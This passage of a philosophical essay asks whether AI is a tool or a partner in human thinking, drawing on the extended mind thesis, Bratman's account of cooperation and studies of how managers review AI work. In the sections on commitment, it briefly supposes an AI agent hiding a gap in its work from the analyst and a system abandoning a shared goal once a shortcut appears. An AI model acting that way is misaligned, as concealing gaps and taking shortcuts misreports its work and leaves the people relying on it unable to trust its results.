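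Whether a task is procedure or integrative reasoning also depends on experience. A trainee has to weigh several things to decide whether a fall in margins matters, while somebody who has done it four hundred times may follow something close to a routine. Klein and Klein also consider the person's purpose. They accept using AI's answer to fix a one-off software bug, but worry about people who are trying to build lasting knowledge. So the same use of AI can harm one person and not another, depending on their experience and purpose.

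### Can AI systems reason?

One objection to the participant argument is that language models don't infer anything. Shah (2025) writes in *Oil and Water* that AI systems perform pattern recognition and only appear to understand. Recent results in mathematics make this view hard to defend, at least with respect to inference.

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that settled a question mathematicians had studied for more than fifty years. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains the problem. A matrix is a table of numbers. Multiplying two matrices with *n* rows and *n* columns the standard way takes about *n*³ multiplications, so doubling *n* makes the work eight times as large. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that needs only about *n*^2.81. By 2024, other researchers had lowered the exponent to about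 2.371, and many expected the lowest possible value to be 2. The proof shows that it is exactly 9/4, so with the best possible methods, doubling the size of very large matrices makes the work about 4.8 times as large.

In October, OpenAI had published a method for multiplying matrices that reaches 9/4. The November proof had to show that no method can do better. If a better method existed, someone could use it to repeatedly shrink a network of small components that tests whether the words in a list are all different. A separate proof shows that these networks can't become that small, so the better method can't exist. Comparing words in a list has no obvious connection with multiplying matrices, and people would call it insight if a mathematician found one. OpenAI also formalised the result in Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows.

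Mathematicians treated the October result much as they would a colleague's. Rafael Pass found an independent proof, and Houxi Lü extended its key step to other number systems. Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam proved the bound for every system where one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. They also showed that this kind of argument can't get below 9/4. Before the end of the month, Shpilka (2026) had written up the method, with an explicit algorithm, in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

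So AI systems do generate inferences and build arguments, and the tool view can't depend on denying it. In this case, the model can't have repeated reasoning from its training texts, because nobody had proved the theorem before. Someone can still maintain that the machine did not reason, but they must then mean more by reasoning than reaching a new conclusion by valid steps, perhaps including awareness of taking those steps.

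The proof is weaker evidence that AI *participates* in anyone's thinking, which would mean contributing while that person is still thinking. Mathematicians who study a finished proof from an AI system are no more thinking with the system than readers of an old paper are thinking with its author. Also, when an analyst asks a model whether a company is worth buying, nothing like Lean can certify the answer line by line, so somebody has to judge it. Supporters of the instrument view start from that judgement.

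### The instrument argument

Various writers defend parts of the instrument argument. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. The person sets the goal and judges the result.
2. The system has no stake in the outcome and cannot answer for its claims.
3. Only beings with mental states think, so a device without them can contribute to thinking but is not a thinker.
4. Calling such a device a partner misleads the people who use it and the people who design it.
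5. So AI is an instrument, and people should describe it as one.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has argued for much of this for years. In *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from a 2021 book, he gives the example of the Da Vinci surgical robot, which makes precise movements inside small body cavities while a surgeon performs the operation by guiding its instruments from a console. Shneiderman calls such devices tele-bots, and uses the word "supertools" for powerful technologies in general, from microscopes and bulldozers to the Bloomberg terminals on which traders follow the markets. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, a University of Maryland Human-Computer Interaction Lab web page about the book, combines the tool view with the amplification view when it describes a future full of "supertools that amplify human abilities".

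The comparison with surgery fits language models badly because a surgeon guides each movement of the instruments, while an analyst doesn't choose each sentence of the model's report. More importantly, setting the goal and judging the result don't distinguish using a tool from directing a subordinate. A head of research who asks a junior analyst for a report does both, but the junior analyst still does the reasoning.

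Shneiderman also argues that people are the creative force in discovery and that scientific papers always have human authors. In *Human-Centered AI*, Shneiderman (2021) urges readers to reject the idea that machines can exceed or replace "any meaningful notion of human intelligence, creativity, and responsibility". The matrix multiplication proof is strong evidence against this view of intelligence and creativity, but it doesn't show that a machine can take responsibility. In October, OpenAI withdrew three other AI-generated papers, none of them checked in Lean, after a sign error was found. The company had to withdraw them itself because a model can't be held accountable for a mistake.

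Shah adds that AI has no needs of its own. A person who looks up a medical condition wants to know the answer and may be afraid of it, but "nothing hangs in the balance for the machine". Even if this is true, it doesn't show that the machine isn't reasoning. A six-year-old who points out that a chess player is about to lose a queen has made a good inference, despite having no stake in the game and no responsibility for it. Having a stake matters more for decisions. How much risk to take with a client's savings depends on what losing them would mean to the client, and someone has to answer to the client afterwards. This is a good reason for people to keep the final judgement, whether or not the model thinks.

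### Thinking and feeling

Much of the instrument argument therefore depends on the claim that only beings with mental states think. Dror and Harnad (2008) defend this claim at length in *Offloading Cognition onto Cognitive Technology*. By a mental state they mean a felt state, and they hold that it feels like something to understand a word or remember what seven times nine is, just as it does to have a migraine. If thinking and knowing are felt states, only something that can feel can think or know. Dror and Harnad compare software to a toaster that works on information instead of bread. It produces results that a person would have to think to produce, but it feels nothing. People can hand part of their work to such devices, as they have long handed work to other people through language, and so think "faster and further". In this view, those who do the thinking are still "the tool-users,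 not the tools".

Dror and Harnad suspect that the word "cognition" makes the opposite view look better than it is, because the word is vague enough to describe something spread across people, notebooks and computers. They ask whether anyone would have said that a library was doing "distributed knowing", or that bookshelves were part of a state of thinking. The same test applies to Ayodele and colleagues, since "AI participates in cognition" sounds fairly modest until it is reworded as "AI does some of the thinking".

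But this definition of thinking also excludes much of what happens in a brain. Dror and Harnad describe someone who can't recall which poet wrote a certain line, goes to sleep, and wakes up with the name Longfellow. The person is conscious of the name but was never conscious of the search for it. If only felt states are thinking, then the brain's search was no more thinking than a web search would have been. Dror and Harnad reply that a brain's unfelt processes are part of the mechanism that produces a person's mental states, while a search engine only supplies input to it. Yet they leave readers to decide whether the unconscious machinery behind a thought might include Google.

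Dror and Harnad also accept that nobody can know for certain whether anyone or anything else has feelings. We judge by how closely a creature or machine resembles us in looks and abilities. They therefore make an exception for a robot that passes the Turing test, which for them means doing everything people can do, well enough that we would perceive it as having a mind. They think such a robot would almost certainly have mental states and be a thinker in its own right. A language model alone doesn't qualify, because their test also covers seeing, moving and handling things. Still, the systems of 2026 are much closer to human performance with words and arguments than those of 2008 were. The claim that AI has no mental states may well be true, but by Dror and Harnad's reasoning it becomes less secure as AI comes to do more of what people do.

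Other definitions of thinking avoid the problem. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Enhancement* (Nyholm, 2023) collects several definitions of intelligence that mention only what a system can do. The philosopher Peter Railton's, for example, equates intelligence with a capacity for solving problems. A machine can meet these definitions without feeling anything. It is much less plausible that a machine could be intelligent if intelligence requires a conscious grasp of meaning. Two people could agree about everything a language model does, and agree that it feels nothing, but still disagree about whether it thinks because one defines thinking by what it achieves and the other by how it feels, and no experiment on analysts would settle their disagreement.

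Dror and Harnad combine the view that AI is a tool with the view that it restructures thinking. They argue that cognitive technology will affect how the brain develops and is organised, much as machinery changed the way people use their muscles, and that "our cognitive tools are reshaping our minds".

### Does partner language mislead people?

Calling AI a partner could mislead people even if the word were accurate. The claim that it misleads them is therefore a reason to avoid the word, but it is not evidence about whether AI is a partner.

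Shneiderman's objection is mostly practical. Designers who imagine a teammate tend to copy human abilities and neglect what computers do better. One team worked on a rescue robot that sent its operators text messages describing what it was "seeing", when a photo or video would have given them more information faster. Still, Shneiderman writes that users "should feel fine about describing their computers as teammates". In *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI*, a message to an email group, Shneiderman (2026) extends the objection to today's AI, calling any computing machine "just a tool (or a supertool)", saying that only people have intentions, and blaming the word "agent" for many misconceptions. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* raises a similar concern about policy, that describing a tool as "making" decisions can blur the responsibility of the people who built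 and deployed it.

Emma Wiles of Boston University and colleagues tested how describing AI as a team member affects users. According to Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, they recruited 1,261 managers and executives in human resources and finance and gave them 20 minutes to review up to five documents that contained errors. They told one group that an unnamed AI tool had written the documents, a second that a human team member called Alex had written them, and a third that an AI team member called Alex-3 had written them.

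*AI agents are not your “coworkers”* (O’Donnell, 2026) reports that people who believed work came from an AI employee caught 18 per cent fewer errors, were 44 per cent more likely to pass questionable work to a manager, and felt less responsible for it. Krass is more cautious, reporting that the differences between the groups were generally too small to be statistically significant. The large effect appeared among managers whose companies already had AI employees. Those reviewing Alex-3's work monitored it 16 per cent less intensively than those reviewing the unnamed tool's work. An effect in one subgroup is weaker evidence than an effect in the whole sample, but it may still matter in practice, since 31 per cent of the managers said they already framed AI as a teammate or employee.

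According to Krass, managers checked most carefully when they thought a human had done the work, so the problem was apparently not that they treated AI too much like a human colleague. The researchers describe AI employees as "delegated producers" that managers do not monitor as they would human subordinates. An employee in this sense takes a task and returns a result. Ayodele and colleagues use "partner" for something whose reasoning people have to examine, and Wiles and colleagues didn't test a label that would encourage this.

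Bye and Kuhlmann (2026), in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, object to the assumption that people who relate to AI as if it were human are confused. They argue that many such users, including many neurodivergent people, know what AI is and find that relating to it this way helps them think. They cite experiments in which humanlike cues led to too much trust in some contexts but not others. They don't dispute the documented harms, and they take no position on whether AI has anything like a mind. They criticize companies and regulators for presuming that users are naive and designing for brief transactions, at the expense of people who think best in a long conversation.

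The word "tool" can mislead people too. In an exchange that Shneiderman quotes in the 2026 message, Shah agrees that AI is by nature a tool, but suggests that "just a tool" understates the practical stakes. Shah thinks AI systems change what their users believe they know, weaken their motivation to learn, and confuse people about who deserves the credit, none of which a hammer does. A simpler danger is that people rarely check a calculator's answers and may treat a model's answers the same way.

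### Who does the work and who governs it

Much of the disagreement so far comes from conflating who carries out the steps of a task with who governs the task, which Ru separates. A 2026 paper by Zhu and colleagues had already distinguished handing over work from handing over the leadership of one's thinking, and Ru does not claim to have invented the idea. In Zhu and colleagues' survey, dependent and autonomous ways of offloading to AI were associated with different motivations and a different sense of agency, although the data were self-reported.

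Suppose an analyst has to decide whether to recommend a heavily indebted company. Before using the AI model, the analyst sets the standard that the company must be able to meet the next three years of repayments from the cash it earns. The model reads five years of accounts, projects the cash flow, compares the company with its competitors and drafts a report that recommends buying. The analyst sends the report back twice, first because two figures have no source and then because the projection ignores a lawsuit. With the lawsuit included, the company fails the standard, and the analyst recommends against it. The model did nearly all the work and much of the inference, but the analyst set the goal and the standard, decided when to stop, and made the judgement.

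In this case, Ayodele and colleagues can call the model a participant because it makes inferences, while Shneiderman can call it a supertool because people control the standard and the final decision. Both descriptions are accurate, because the participant argument is mostly about who carries out the steps and the instrument argument is mostly about who governs them. They still disagree about whether the model's inferences count as thinking, which depends on how thinking is defined.

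Now suppose a second analyst asks the model only how to judge a company like this one. The model suggests five criteria, a number of points for each, and a rule to buy anything that scores over 70. The analyst likes the list and doesn't use the model again. Over the next two days, the analyst reads the accounts, works out every ratio by hand, scores the company and writes the report. The company gets 74 points, so the analyst recommends it. The analyst has worked carefully, but the five criteria don't include pending lawsuits, and the analyst never considers them.

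The second analyst used few prompts, but the model supplied the definition of a good company, the steps to follow and the point at which to decide. Counting prompts would therefore understate the model's role. In Ru's framework, someone can perform many operations personally while accepting the AI's framing of the problem, its criteria and its direction.

Nyholm discusses a more extreme case, the man who placed the stones for the Go program AlphaGo. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in four games out of five. AlphaGo chose every move, and an employee of DeepMind, the company that built it, put each stone where the program recommended. Even here, people had decided that there would be a match and that the aim was to win it. Ru distinguishes this kind of control, over what a whole activity is for, from the local control that a single operation needs.

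The second analyst is a problem for the instrument argument whether or not AI is conscious. The argument assumes that the person sets the goal and judges the result. This analyst chose the general goal and signed the recommendation, but judged the company entirely by the model's standards. A supporter of the instrument view can reply that people also take criteria from textbooks, and nobody calls a textbook a participant in thinking. This is a good reply, and it shows that the case doesn't prove the participant view. But a supporter who makes it can no longer claim that using an instrument puts a person in charge of the thinking. Whether the person is in charge depends on the particular piece of work, and it can differ between two analysts who use the same model in the same office.

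Asking for reasons is one way to find out. Ru mentions an account by Fábrega that ties cognitive governance to a person's ability to reconstruct and defend the reasons behind finished work. The first analyst could explain why three years of repayments matter more than last year's profit, while the second could explain how the company reached 74 but might have little to say about why 70 is enough.

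Shneiderman's own proposals suggest that people don't automatically control the tools they use, and that designers still have to bring about some of that control. According to the 2026 message, ChatGPT has 25 built-in styles that most users don't know about and so are unlikely to ask for. Shneiderman would add a control panel to the chat window where users could choose goals, styles, tones and formats, partly to make clear that they are responsible for the results. If people always set their own goals, they would have less need for a panel to remind them of the choices.

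## Part of one's own mind or a second agent

Calling AI a participant in thinking may mean that it becomes part of the user's own mind, as memory is, or that it is a second thinker working with the user. Both ideas go further than the tool view, but they don't fit together well. People generally act on what they remember without asking for reasons, but they do ask a colleague for them. Ayodele and colleagues use both ideas. They base their claim that AI is a partner on a theory about the boundaries of a single mind, then describe its outputs as contributions for the person to evaluate.

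### Otto's notebook

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed the theory in *The Extended Mind* (1998). One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can rotate a shape mentally or press a button to rotate it on the screen. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that a quarter turn takes about 1,000 milliseconds mentally but only about 300 with the button, including the time to select it. They also found that players often press the button to see whether a shape would fit at all.

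Clark and Chalmers then imagine a future player with a brain implant that turns the shapes as fast as the computer does. They argue that if turning a shape with the implant is part of the player's thinking, so is turning it with the button, because the computation is the same and only its location differs. They draw from this a general rule, now called the parity principle, that a part of the world is part of the cognitive process when it does something we would readily accept as cognitive if it happened in the head.

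Clark and Chalmers's other main example is about beliefs. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga hears about it too, remembers the address and walks there. She already believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it, just as people believe many things that aren't on their minds. They think Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga. If he had written down 51st Street by mistake, he would have gone to 51st Street, even if everything inside his head had been the same.

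A common reply is that Otto believed only that the address was in the notebook, and formed a belief about the museum's location when he read it. Clark and Chalmers answer that we could also say Inga believes only that the address is in her memory, and then consults it. Nobody describes her that way, because the extra step explains nothing. They think it explains nothing about Otto either, since he uses the notebook as habitually as Inga uses her memory.

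Clark and Chalmers don't want everything a person consults to count as part of the mind. *Memento's Revenge*, Clark's later reply to critics, gives three conditions. The resource must be reliably available and typically used. The person must more or less automatically accept what it provides, without the scrutiny they would give to other people's opinions. And the information must be easy to get at when the person needs it. Otto's notebook and the implant meet these conditions. A book in Clark's home library doesn't, and neither does Google on a phone, because people don't automatically believe what they find there.

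Other people usually don't count as part of one's mind either, but there can be exceptions. Clark and Chalmers cite a newspaper story about the basketball coach John Wooden, who rarely remembered names, and his wife Nell, who rarely forgot them and supplied them when the couple met people at tournaments. On this theory, Nell could have been both a second agent and part of her husband's memory for names, so the two roles don't strictly exclude each other. But it is hard to see how he could have treated the same name both as something he remembered and as her opinion, to be weighed before he used it.

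### Why coupling may not be enough

The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* by joking that a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 "because it was coupled to the mathematician." They accuse Clark of inferring that an object is part of someone's thinking from the fact that it is connected to the person in the right way, and they call this the coupling-constitution fallacy. Nerves, for example, connect to muscles and make them contract, but they aren't part of the muscles. In a blog post, *"Defending the Bounds of Cognition" Revisited 2* (2010), Aizawa repeats an older example about the kidneys. The heart and blood vessels affect how the kidneys filter blood, but the filtering happens only in the kidneys.

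Adams and Aizawa think that whether something is part of a person's thinking depends on the kind of process inside it, so we need a "mark of the cognitive". They propose that cognition consists of certain kinds of causal process that involve non-derived content, meaning content that doesn't depend on a convention. The words in Otto's notebook get their meaning from how English speakers use them, but his thought about the museum doesn't. Human memory also follows patterns that notebooks don't. For example, people remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle. Adams and Aizawa admit that psychology has no well-established theory of what makes a process cognitive.

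Clark replies that the brain uses conventional symbols too, as when someone imagines the overlapping circles of a Venn diagram. Adams and Aizawa answer that an imagined circle need not get its meaning the way one on paper does. They add that they require a cognitive process to have only some non-derived content. Clark thinks this concedes the point, because Otto's brain can supply such content whenever he reads the notebook. Clark also doubts that the brain's own mechanisms have much in common with one another, so differences between a brain and a notebook may matter less than they seem to.

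Clark's most important reply is that it makes almost no sense to ask whether a single part of a thinker, such as a pencil or a neuron, is "cognitive". Nobody supposes that one neuron thinks that 2 + 2 = 4. In a passage that Aizawa quotes in *Notes on Clark's Review 4* (2010), Clark explains that the coupling is there to show which thinker a part belongs to. The two halves of the brain belong to one system partly because each constantly affects the other. Aizawa replies that we can know what a thing belongs to without knowing what kind of thing it is. A monitor, for example, belongs to a computer but may not compute anything.

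This answers the joke, because Clark's argument never required the pencil itself to think. In *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark (2006) attributes much of the dispute to the two sides misunderstanding each other. Aizawa's distinction still matters for AI. A person may rely on a model so heavily that it becomes theirs in some sense, but that doesn't make it a partner in thinking, and it might only be a tool they own.

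*From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* (Miłkowski, Clowes and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes the extended mind from a more modest position, embedded cognition, which holds that thinking depends heavily on a person's surroundings but that they aren't literally part of the mind. An analyst who can hardly work without a language model fits either description. Taking the model away would hurt the analyst's work in both cases, so we can't tell from a drop in performance which description is right.

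### A language model in place of the notebook

Language models have weakened one part of Adams and Aizawa's case. They argued that brains process information in their own way, and their evidence was that a brain can handle language and recognise faces in varied conditions, while DVD players, phones and personal computers could not. Computers now do both. Adams and Aizawa can still reply that language models work differently from brains, or that the models' words, like the words in the notebook, have only derived content.

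But if this reply failed and a language model did have thoughts with content of their own, it would bear the mark of the cognitive even before an analyst opened a chat window. That would make it a thinker, but would give us no reason to count it as part of the *analyst's* mind. So the better a model does on Adams and Aizawa's test, the more it looks like a second agent.

In *Extending Minds with Generative AI*, Clark (2025) applies the theory to AI, arguing that it is "our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems" that incorporate non-biological resources, and that recognising this should change how we think about AI's threats and promises. Clark also writes of "human-AI collaborations" becoming the norm. The two descriptions suggest different relationships with AI, since someone who has incorporated a resource isn't collaborating with it. In an interview quoted by Stephen Downes, a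 writer on education and technology, Clark says he expects people to extend their minds with more personalised AI. Clark counts outside information as part of the mind if it is "properly integrated with the stuff known by the bio-core".

Personalisation matters because a general chatbot is more like Google on a phone than like Otto's notebook. A model that retrieves facts from an analyst's own notes and past reports is much closer to the notebook. But the company that runs the model can replace it with another version, whereas Otto's notebook changes only when somebody writes in it.

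Smart, Clowes and Clark, in *ChatGPT, extended* (2025), consider whether a language model and an outside store of documents together form an extended cognitive or computational system. They built Digital Andy, which answers questions about the extended mind using retrieval-augmented generation, meaning that it looks up relevant passages in the store and uses them to write its answer. They could instead have trained the model further on Clark's writings, which would have changed its internal parameters. With retrieval, the model has both an internal memory and an external one. In this case, the model corresponds to Otto and the documents to his notebook. If that comparison is right, a model can itself be extended, as well as extending a person.

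Otto also consciously accepted each fact when he wrote it in his notebook, whereas a model can produce an analysis that nobody has ever accepted or even seen. Clark and Chalmers mention this past acceptance in their 1998 paper but aren't sure that belief requires it, and Clark's later list leaves it out. The requirement matters much more for AI than for a notebook, because without it, an analyst who always trusts the model would already believe whatever it would say about thousands of companies the analyst has never considered. The analyst would also believe some contradictions, since models sometimes answer differently when someone rewords a question.

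The Tetris example is a better guide to a model's reasoning because it concerns processes rather than stored beliefs. If the model's comparison of two companies happened in the analyst's head, we would call it thinking. The same is true of a junior colleague's comparison, yet nobody concludes that the colleague's reasoning belongs to the analyst. Deciding whose reasoning it is therefore requires further conditions, and Ayodele and colleagues have their own list.

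### Four conditions for a cognitive partner

Ayodele and colleagues adapt the extended mind thesis into four coupling conditions. They call AI a cognitive partner when a person's work with it meets all four. They don't apply the conditions to a notebook, but Otto's notebook, the best-known example of the extended mind thesis, fits them well.

| Condition | What it requires | Otto and his notebook |
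|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The AI is consistently available, and the person routinely turns to it | He always carries the notebook and checks it before he says he doesn't know |
| Integration | The person uses its outputs in reasoning without verifying all of them independently | He walks to the address without asking anyone else |
| Automatic endorsement | The person accepts its outputs as credible at first sight, but may override them | He believes what he reads there |
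| Reciprocal adaptation | The person adapts their thinking to what the AI can do, and their direction shapes its outputs | He has learned to write things down, and what he writes determines what he later reads |

A paper notebook clearly meets the first three conditions, so those conditions can't separate a partner from a tool. Ayodele and colleagues could call Otto's notebook a partner too, but that would undercut their claim that AI is a new kind of thing. They also argue that generative AI meets the conditions more fully than older software. But a careful user's AI meets at least one condition, automatic endorsement, less fully than Otto's notebook does.

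Automatic endorsement also conflicts with their reason for calling AI a participant. They contrast a language model with a statistics program because the model's outputs "require evaluative engagement". But the extended mind thesis covers only resources that people mostly *don't* evaluate, and Clark's example of something people do evaluate is other people's opinions. An analyst who examines the model's argument, asks for its sources and rejects half of it is treating the model as a colleague.

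Ayodele and colleagues offer a partial answer by saying that endorsement applies only "within appropriate domains and confidence levels". The analyst might accept the model's figures without checking each one and still argue with its recommendation. This is sensible, but it means the model is closest to being part of the analyst's mind when it supplies figures and closest to a reasoning partner when it recommends something. Awkwardly, an analyst who accepts the whole report unread also meets the endorsement condition better than one who checks it, even though Ayodele and colleagues consider such use the central danger of AI in education.

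The remaining condition, reciprocal adaptation, isn't new with AI. Clark and Chalmers described a person and an outside object as linked in a "two-way interaction". As the table shows, even the notebook meets the condition on a literal reading, and so does a calculator. People learn to set out problems so that a calculator can do them, and the keys they press determine what it displays.

A stricter condition would require the AI itself to adjust to the person. This would draw a real distinction between active devices and passive ones such as notebooks and calculators, but many active devices are still tools. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2025) discusses a smart racket that anticipates a player's movements and adjusts them to improve the stroke. The player and the racket adapt to each other many times in a game, but the racket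 gives no reasons and proposes no conclusions.

Mutual adjustment also doesn't show whether two things form one mind. The two halves of a brain constantly affect each other, but so do two people in a long argument, who still have separate minds. Ayodele and colleagues call the question of who had a thought arbitrary and compare it to asking which of two brain regions had it. But an analyst whose AI-written report leaves out a lawsuit has a good reason to ask. The analyst should check the model's next report more carefully if the model missed the lawsuit, but should change the instructions if they told it to ignore legal matters.

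### Can a person and an AI system cooperate?

If AI is a second agent, whether it is a partner depends on what it and the person do together. The philosopher Michael Bratman's *Shared Cooperative Activity* (1992) gives an influential account of doing things together. Suppose two people are painting a house. For this to be a shared activity, each must intend that they paint it together, because both intend to and by following plans that fit together. They may have different reasons for painting it, and they needn't agree on every detail beforehand. But if one insists on red all over and the other on blue, their plans can't fit. They must also know about each other's intentions, and neither may force the other to take part.

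Bratman identifies three features of such cooperation. Each person responds to the other's intentions and actions, knowing that the other is trying to do the same. Each is committed to the joint activity, and each is committed to helping the other do their part if needed. Two singers who perform a duet well but wouldn't help each other recover from a missed note are acting together, but they aren't cooperating in Bratman's full sense.

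Suppose an analyst and a current AI agent write a report on a company together. The agent is responsive, at least in its behaviour. It revises the forecast when the analyst objects to an assumption, and it can ask which of two readings of the instructions is right. The analyst has to respond too, and people who are better at taking another's perspective tend to do better with AI. The agent also fits its plans to the analyst's easily, perhaps too easily. An agent that accepts any change the analyst asks for is only complying, whereas each person in the house-painting case has a plan that the other has to take into account.

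Commitment is harder to judge. In Bratman's wider theory, an intention, unlike a mere wish, settles what to do, guides further planning, and normally stays in place unless the person finds a reason to reconsider. An AI agent that works on a report for several hours does something similar when it splits the job into steps, tries another route after a failure, and rejects a step that would spoil a later one. Having the goal only because the analyst assigned it doesn't by itself disqualify the agent, since the junior colleague also works on the report because somebody asked, and Bratman allows people to cooperate for different reasons.

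A better test of commitment is what happens when the work goes wrong. A committed agent would point out a mistake in the analyst's own section without being asked. If it couldn't open a file it needed, it would tell the analyst instead of hiding the gap. Both behaviors also bear on mutual support, and they may vary between systems and between tasks. The human can fail this test too. An analyst who gives the agent no background and forwards the result unread isn't committed to supporting the agent's part of the work, so the two aren't cooperating, however capable the agent is.

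Whether an AI agent can meet Bratman's remaining conditions depends on which mental states one is willing to attribute to it. The analyst can't know the agent's intentions if it has none. The ban on coercion is also hard to apply, because an AI agent may refuse some requests but usually can't turn down the job. Whether that counts as coercion depends on whether the agent has a will to override.

### Functional and authentic collaboration

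Yan (2025), in *From Passive Tool to Socio-cognitive Teammate*, holds that AI can be a *functional* collaborator but not an *authentic* one. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Authentic collaboration requires shared intentionality, the ability to share goals, beliefs and attention with somebody else.
2. This requires two subjects who have such mental states and recognise each other as conscious.
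3. AI systems have no consciousness or subjective experience, and they process symbols without understanding them.
4. So an AI system can't be an authentic collaborator.

Functional collaboration requires only the right observable behaviour and a good outcome. The system takes turns, plays a role such as critic, offers other points of view and helps towards a shared goal. Yan thinks educators and designers should aim for this rather than try to build a conscious partner. In one study that Yan cites, physics students discussed problems with an "AI peer", and their test scores rose by 10.5 percentage points. They knew the AI might be wrong up to 40 per cent of the time, so they had a clear reason to treat its answers as another student's opinions. The result suggests that functional collaboration can work whether or not the AI understands the subject.

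Yan's third premise links consciousness and understanding. The two are linked if understanding is a felt state, as Dror and Harnad hold, but not if understanding depends on what a system can do.

Yan cites Bratman's paper to support the first premise, but Bratman's conditions don't mention consciousness. They require intentions, which Bratman explains mainly by their role in planning and coordination. If a system without feelings could have states that play this role, it could in principle meet most of the conditions. Yan can reply that such states would only be imitations of intentions. That is a respectable position, but it needs an argument beyond the claim that AI isn't conscious, because people who accept the planning account will ask what the imitations lack.

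Consciousness may matter for other parts of working together. A colleague can feel let down, and the analyst can owe them an apology, but neither obviously affects whether the two of them worked out together that the company can't repay its debts.

The contrast between functional and authentic collaboration also leaves out commitment to the joint goal. A system could behave like an excellent collaborator throughout a short exercise but abandon the goal as soon as a shortcut became available. It would count as a functional collaborator during the exercise, yet lack the commitment that Bratman requires. We can test for this commitment without settling whether the system is conscious, by changing the circumstances and watching whether it keeps to the goal. Someone deciding how far to rely on an AI system would probably find the result more useful than knowing whether the system has experiences.

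### Between one mind and two

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo think that neither theories of the extended mind nor theories of social life quite fit generative AI. Otto's notebook does nothing until he uses it, whereas a language model produces new material of its own. But they deny that current AI systems are real agents. They call people's behaviour purposeful and AI's only "purpose-structured", because the system learned its patterns from things that people made for a purpose. They compare this to road signs. A stop sign has no aims, although people put it there for a reason. A system that learned from traffic data where to put new signs would arrange them sensibly without having any aims either.

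"Generative Midtended Cognition and Artificial Intelligence" coins the word "midtended" for a process between *intended* and *extended*. Midtended cognition takes place when a system's interventions become part of how a person intentionally makes something, while the person "keeps some sense of agency or authorship" over the result. The paper's opening example involves only people. A speaker at a conference says that the philosopher Gilles Deleuze is inspiring but that his writing is too... and can't find the word. A colleague suggests "abstruse", and the speaker uses it to finish the sentence, which still expresses the speaker's own opinion.

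Their account depends on depth, their term for how finely the two contributions interlock. At the shallow end, which they class as conversation, one side hands the other a complete text or picture, or a whole sentence or paragraph. At deeper levels, the exchange happens word by word or note by note, as in jazz improvisation, and then by single letters or small movements. They speak of midtention at these deeper levels. A connection to the body or the brain itself would be deeper still. A second dimension, width, is how much the system takes into account, from the last word typed to everything the person has ever written or read.

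By this measure, most of what people do with chatbots is conversation. An analyst who asks for a report, criticises it and asks for another is dealing with something like a colleague, even if Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo wouldn't call it one. Autocomplete in email or code is closer to midtention. AI agents that take on whole tasks are further from it, because they return more work at once and take longer to do it.

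A person can control whether an outside contribution becomes part of their own thinking if it is small enough to evaluate against an intention they already have. A speaker who hears "abstruse" can tell almost at once whether it is the right word by comparing it with what they were about to say. An analyst can't check a twenty-page report this way, because they didn't already have twenty pages in mind.

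Even a small contribution can change the intention, though. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo gave the unfinished sentence about Deleuze to ChatGPT, which ended it with "dense and abstract for some readers". A speaker who accepted this ending would have expressed a milder opinion, partly about the readers, and might not have noticed. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo recognise that people may adopt a suggestion out of trust or laziness, or because they fear that their own work is worse. Their definition requires only *some sense* of authorship, which people in these cases may well have. It therefore can't be used to determine whether someone is still in control of what they are making.

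Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, go further and argue that AI should count as a component of the user's own thinking. Writing about AI safety, they want researchers to treat the person and the AI as one system whose parts regulate each other, rather than treating AI as an outside agent that people must restrain. Under this arrangement, which they call cognitive co-regulation, the person keeps responsibility for goals, values and judgement, while the AI contributes large-scale pattern recognition and inference. They associate the extended mind thesis with the view of AI as a tool, whereas Ayodele and colleagues use it to argue that AI is not a tool.

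Their proposal also combines the two pictures. They want AI to be part of the self, but they want people to set boundaries, ask for justifications and compare sources, as they ordinarily would with somebody else's claims. These aims are compatible, since people also check their own memories and correct their own impulses. But if self-control is the model, people need a standard to check the AI against, and the AI may have supplied that standard too.

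Gutoreva and colleagues consider the objection that real coordination requires both sides to share a goal and adapt to each other at similar speeds. They reply that people often coordinate well despite contributing unequally, and that a shared aim can emerge during an interaction. This is a fair answer to anyone who requires equal partners, but a weaker one to Bratman, who allows unequal contributions but still requires both sides to have intentions. Gutoreva and colleagues set aside the question of whether both sides have intentions because they are interested in how the interaction affects people's thinking.

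They acknowledge that nobody has directly validated their framework and that its main ideas are hard to measure. One measure they suggest is the mutual information between a person's decisions and the AI's. For two sets of decisions *X* and *Y*, this is *I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*Y*), where *H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about *X* in bits and *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once *Y* is known. Suppose the model recommends buying half of the companies it assesses. If the analyst always agrees, the mutual information is 1 bit per decision, the maximum. If the analyst rejects one in five recommendations to buy and one in five recommendations not to buy, it falls to about 0.28 bits.

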